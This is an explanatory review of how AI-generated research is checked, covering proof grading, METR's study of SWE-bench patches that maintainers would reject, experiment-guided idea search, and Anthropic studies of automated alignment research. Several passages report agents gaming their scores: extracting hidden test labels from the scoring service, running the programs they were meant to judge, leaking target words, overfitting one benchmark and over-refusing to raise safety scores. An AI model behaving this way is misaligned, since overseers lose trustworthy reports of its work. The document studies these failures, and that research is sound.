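Few experiments keep the generator the same and change only how its work is checked. Koren (2026) tried this in *Theorist Toolbox* on one problem in economic theory. Claude Opus 4.8 worked alone, then with a second model that tried to refute its claims, and finally in a team of agents with a reviewer. The second model led to the discovery of three false claims, and the reviewer rejected one part of the team's project. Claude produced the most polished text when it worked alone, with the least checking. But Koren ran each method only once, the three runs developed different solutions, and nobody has verified the final results, so the study only illustrates what outside checking can catch.

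### Tests compared with maintainers' decisions

Software gives a cleaner comparison because two evaluators can be applied to the same code. Epoch AI explains that SWE-bench Verified uses two sets of tests to decide whether an agent's patch passes: tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked whether patches that pass these tests are good enough to use. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. They reviewed 296 AI-written contributions to the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that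 pass. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) LeadDev puts the share at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them human-written patches known to be good, without telling them which patches were which. Their decisions on these patches show how often they reject acceptable work. As a hypothetical example, if they approved 80% of the good human patches and 40% of the AI patches, the adjusted approval rate for the AI patches would be 40/80, or 50%. This adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally likely to reject good patches from either source.

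Maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, but also because they broke unrelated code or failed at their main purpose, according to daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. The Decoder reports that many rejections were for functional errors of this kind. The tests had therefore accepted some wrong programs, as they did in the earlier work on automatic repair.

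Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write a project's tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. Those rejections make a benchmark score too low, while patches that pass the tests but that maintainers reject make it too high.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable patches. Human developers normally revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, but the agents could not. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

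A search that keeps generating patches until one passes might do worse than the agents in METR's study, because patches accepted after many attempts are less trustworthy, as on the HumanEval tasks. METR did not test this.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2025 that used large-scale expert review to assess research ideas from language models. The ideas often looked convincing but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out.

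Comparing opinions of an idea with the results of trying it keeps the idea the same, as METR did with code. But the results also depend on who carries it out. A good idea can fail because of a programming mistake, and a skilled researcher can quietly fix a weak one.

Si and colleagues then built a search that selects ideas by their results instead of their appeal. A language model proposes ideas in plain English. An automated system writes the code for each idea, trains a model with it, and uses the measured result as the idea's score. In later rounds, some of the new ideas combine earlier ones that beat the starting method, and the rest must differ from earlier ideas. Each search ran for ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas.

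The team tried this on two tasks. One was to improve a method for training a small language model to solve mathematics problems. The other was to train a small language model faster.

| Task | Starting method | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to reach the target quality | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

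On the first task, the search beat good students from a Stanford course, but on the second it was still far behind the best specialists in a public contest.

Testing mattered because most of the gains came from a small number of ideas. On the mathematics task, ideas that changed the training algorithm averaged between 44.5% and 46.5% accuracy, depending on which language model proposed them. The starting method reached 48.0%, so choosing such an idea at random would have lowered accuracy on average. The best ones reached 60.0% to 67.4%. The highest accuracy overall, 69.4%, came from carefully tuning a simplified version of the starting method.

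Si and colleagues also compared the search with best-of-N on the training-speed task, using GPT-5 for both. The two had similar results after 80 ideas, but the evolutionary search was clearly ahead after 160 and 240. Both methods scored ideas by experiment, so the comparison shows the value of building on earlier results but does not measure the effect of replacing experts with experiments.

### What measured results leave out

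An experiment can score an idea only if the code runs. On the mathematics task, the code for Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran successfully 84% of the time when Sonnet wrote it and 42% of the time when GPT-5 did. The evaluator can therefore falsely reject a promising idea because the model failed to write working code for it.

Experiments can have loopholes too. During development, several ideas for training faster gave the model access to the words it was supposed to predict. The team prevented this by revealing one word at a time in the final test. It also kept the test settings constant and, on the mathematics task, stored the test code where the system could not change it.

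The reported scores are probably somewhat too high because of the winner's curse. On the mathematics task, each idea's score was its highest accuracy during training, and the search then picked the best of about 500 ideas using the same validation problems. The 0.6-point lead over the best student could be luck, although the students also competed on validation accuracy. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas work with larger models or other data.

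An accurate measurement can still be used ineffectively. The team also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model that proposes ideas for higher scores. On the mathematics task, the average score, with failed ideas counted as zero, rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best score showed no clear improvement. The model had learned to propose simple ideas that were sure to run. On the training-speed task, two such ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. A researcher looking for one breakthrough would prefer a more varied set, even with a lower average.

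### The comparisons side by side

Feng and colleagues' grading and METR's review come closest to isolating the evaluator's effect, because each applied two evaluators to the same answers. The 2025 studies of research ideas isolate it only partly, because their results also depend on the skill of the person carrying out each idea. Comparing Aletheia with AlphaProof Nexus does not isolate it. The experiment-guided search doesn't either, because Si and colleagues did not run a matching search in which experts or an LLM judge chose the ideas. A direct test would have a judge rank a batch of ideas before anyone ran them, then compare the top-ranked ideas with those that performed best.

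| Study | Evaluator used | Stricter measure | Size of the gap | Confounders | Isolates the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | LLM judge approves a written proof | Mathematicians grade it | 31.5% of approved answers correct, 6.5% on the intended question | Graders sometimes disagree | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues and Tsoukalas and colleagues | LLM judge approves a written proof | Lean accepts a formal proof | 68.5% of judge-approved answers flawed; Lean excludes logical errors | Different models, problems and budgets | No |
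| Shao and colleagues | Trained verifier scores a written proof | Experts grade the top-scoring proofs | Apparently small on contest problems, but no error rate given | Easier and clearer problems than open research | Mostly, for the selected proofs |
| METR | Patch passes the tests | Maintainers would merge it | About half of passing patches rejected | Maintainers are inconsistent and also judge code quality | Yes |
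| 2025 studies described by Si and colleagues | Experts read an idea | Researchers carry it out | Convincing ideas often ineffective | Skill of the person doing the work | In part |
| Si and colleagues | Short experiment on a small model | Larger models and other data | Not measured | Scores come from the data used for selection | No |

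## Can alignment research be automated by generating and selecting?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Search can automate this work only if a person or a program can tell good alignment research from bad. Experiments can score some ideas, as in the model-training tasks in the last section, but other work produces arguments that no available experiment can settle.

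### Is it easier to evaluate research than to produce it?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, argued for automating alignment research in 2022 in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wrote that human researchers only need to align a system that can make more progress on alignment than they can, rather than solve every alignment problem themselves. People would still have to judge that system's work, and Leike thinks they could, because evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he made the same claim about academic research, including alignment research.

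This plan needs evaluation to be good enough, not just easier than generation. Finding the flaw in a safety argument might take a tenth of the effort of writing the argument and still be beyond most reviewers. Because of the precision ceiling, evaluation has to be even better when sound results are rare.

In the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei makes the related claim that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve. The tasks best suited to training have an objectively right answer and a check that is fast, works on many candidates at once, closely tracks true quality and gives graded scores. Wei accepts that other tasks are harder to verify than to do. Anyone can propose a scientific hypothesis, for example, but testing it may take years. People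 can also make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or a set of tests. If Wei is right, AI should make fast progress on alignment problems for which researchers can build a good test, but little progress on problems that nobody knows how to test.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputes that verification is generally easier than generation. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. One reply is that an evaluator can reject any program it can't follow and ask for another. It will then reject more good programs but accept fewer bad ones, and this works if the generator can produce good candidates that are also easy to check. Mathematicians can require a Lean proof, but nobody yet knows how to require an equally clear demonstration that a powerful AI system is safe.

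In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that people's views on verification shape their views on delegation. If checking work is generally easy, as he takes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to believe, then delegating it is generally viable. Wentworth doubts that checking is easy even for household goods. A buyer can check a chair's price and colour in the shop, but not whether it will cause back pain after a year, so manufacturers have less reason to prevent it. He expects AI systems to deliver the qualities that people can easily check, but thinks safety also requires some that they can't. His objection depends on important flaws staying hidden even when evaluators have time, tools and critics to help them.

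In his 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats evaluation as a central difficulty but says that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. Experiments give feedback on empirical questions, such as whether a training method makes a model lie less. Whether a model that passes every test might still be hiding its aims is a largely conceptual question, and experts often disagree about whether a conceptual argument is any good. Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating the empirical work, but that would be enough only if empirical results settled the conceptual questions or at least helped people judge the answers.

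### Agents that study weak supervision

Anthropic has tested automation on the empirical part. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who supervise an AI more capable than themselves. Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, is one of the authors. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

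(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. The agents shared their findings and code, and each started from a different, loosely described idea. Without different starting points, they soon settled on similar methods and made less progress.

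The 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting test score, so the score was no longer a held-out measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results on other tasks, where the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, performance improved by half a percentage point, which could be chance. They suspect that they adapted the method poorly.

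The agents also found loopholes. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On the coding task, another ran the programs it was supposed to judge. Anthropic later reported that Claude can extract the hidden test labels from the scoring service. It could do this by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rises. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

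Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, and called it "unusually well-suited to automation". The company hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train AI systems to evaluate vaguer research tasks. People would still need a reliable way to tell whether those evaluators were right.

### A search for fixes to ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next study dealt with unwanted behaviour directly. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten failures:

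- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- compliance with jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark data.

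Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed, then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its score is zero. The search therefore favours methods that help on every benchmark.

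The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then used those results to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another test for the ones they chose. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents difficult conversations and another judges the replies. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison, including on models up to 4.7 times as large.

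### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The agents could revise their proposals after each score, while the human researchers submitted theirs without seeing any results, so this does not show that the agents had better ideas to begin with. Chen and colleagues therefore say that they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". They add that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so the winner's curse inflates it. A fairer test would compare the human ideas with the agents' first proposals, or give people the same number of trials.

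On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both relied on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, though the agents' method added refinements. In another experiment, 30 searches that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both results suggest that trying and revising methods mattered more than the starting idea.

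### Do the scores measure alignment or only tested behaviour?

The results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When the agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third, so it had overfitted to the first. Using several benchmarks reduces this overfitting but does not remove it.

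For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking. The table shows the average Petri score on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

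Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Above the middle, methods with higher benchmark scores were little or no safer in the Petri conversations. This resembles overoptimisation, but the small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. Chen and colleagues say four methods per failure are too few to tell. Petri's judge is a language model, so it may also miss some unsafe behaviour.

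A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In a week-long search on a larger model, GLM-4-32B, the agents optimised Petri scores for ten kinds of harm together. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6, and 69 of the 73 rejected submissions had failed the refusal check. Chen and colleagues caught this shortcut because they had expected it, and they would have had no check to stop one that nobody expected.

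The check on general ability was weaker. It usually missed drops of less than about 11 to 13 points on the instruction-following test, and scores on that test dropped for all ten chosen methods. No single drop was large enough to rule out chance. But if training had no effect and the results were independent, the probability of all ten scores dropping would be about 1 in 1,000. The true probability is somewhat higher because several searches started from the same model. The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described the methods as preserving general capability. The later version changed this to "largely preserving" and limited the title to well-characterized failures.

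In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the safety gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. But Petri also guided this search, so the 65% is not a held-out result. The team did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

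### Questions without a score

Agents did much worse on questions that no benchmark could score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then graded each agent's version.

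The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most technical problems themselves, but the graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with reasonable hypotheses but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

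These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did well in Chen and colleagues' study. The lack of a good score could plausibly explain the difference, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Kirgis and colleagues' agents each developed one paper instead of generating many and selecting the best, so the experiment did not test a search over whole papers.

Such a search would need a reliable reviewer. The AI reviewer built into the system rejected every draft and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects every paper would have looked just as accurate. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

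Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some team members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they disclose this as a possible bias. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in many of the same ways when the data-detection task was repeated with it, though this agent spent its budget in just over two days. The team plans to test newer models on more papers.

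### What a false acceptance would cost

A false acceptance in alignment research could lead people to trust an unsafe AI system. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe how this could happen without any sabotage by the AI. Suppose each AI system helps to align a more capable successor. If the research contains a systematic error that neither people nor AI systems notice, people wrongly conclude that the successor is safe. Bowkis and colleagues think this is a serious risk because alignment research includes many important tasks that are vague and hard to supervise.

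The success formula gives an idea of how good the evaluator would have to be. Suppose 5% of a system's results are sound, reviewers accept 90% of those, and accepting a flawed result does 100 times as much harm as accepting a sound one does good. If reviewers accept a share f of the flawed results, using the accepted results does more good than harm only if

0.9 × 0.05 > 100 × f × 0.95

The reviewers can therefore accept at most about one in every 2,100 flawed results. To show with 95% confidence that they meet this standard, a team would have to give them about 6,300 flawed results and see them accept none. Someone would also have to know that all 6,300 were flawed, which is impossible for errors that every available expert misses.

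A mistake does less harm when people can discover and reverse it. If a training method reduces deception only on the benchmarks, and a later audit reveals this, the developer can discard the method and retrain the model. If people wrongly judge a new system to be safe, the mistake is harder to correct once that system produces and checks the research on its own successor.
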